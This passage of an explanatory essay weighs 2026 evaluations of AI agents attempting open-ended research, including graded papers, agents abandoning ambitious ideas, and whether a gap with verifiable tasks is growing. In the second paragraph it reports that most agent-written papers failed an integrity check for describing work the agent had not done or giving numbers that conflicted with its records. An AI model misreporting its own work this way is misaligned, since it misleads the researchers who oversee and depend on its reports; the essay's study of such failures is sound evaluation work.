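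Their main evidence is an experiment that all three of them helped run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents ran all their experiments without human help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent.

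Two other evaluations found something similar in October. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at American national laboratories to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good one must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. An integrity check rejected 114 of the papers, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement.

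That last result fits the argument less well than it seems to. A computer could measure the improvement, so the agents had a checker and still did badly. Part of their difficulty may be coming up with new ideas when each test is slow and expensive, which is a different problem from having no way to test them.

Some evidence also counts against the chasm. Kirgis and colleagues list two AI systems whose papers reviewers judged good enough for a conference or workshop. They give good reasons for caution. A company can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and an experiment at a leading AI conference suggested that different reviewers would have rejected about half of its accepted papers. But their own method could underrate AI papers, because the graders had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew that AI had written the papers.

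Poor judgement also doesn't fully explain the agents' failures, since their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents sent drafts to these reviewers dozens of times and never had one accepted, but they responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger experiment, where agents reliably found mistakes when they could run the code but had few new ideas.

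Some experts blamed the software around the model for the low scores, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of an article from the publisher of *Nature*. But Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the tasks with a different model and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are out of date, though, and two papers about AI can't show much about medicine or policy.

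The weakest part of the claim is that the gap is growing. All these experiments measured a gap at one point in time, and none gave the same open-ended task to several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with newer models. If the scores stay near 1 or 2 out of 6 while results on verifiable tasks keep improving, they will have evidence that the gap is growing.
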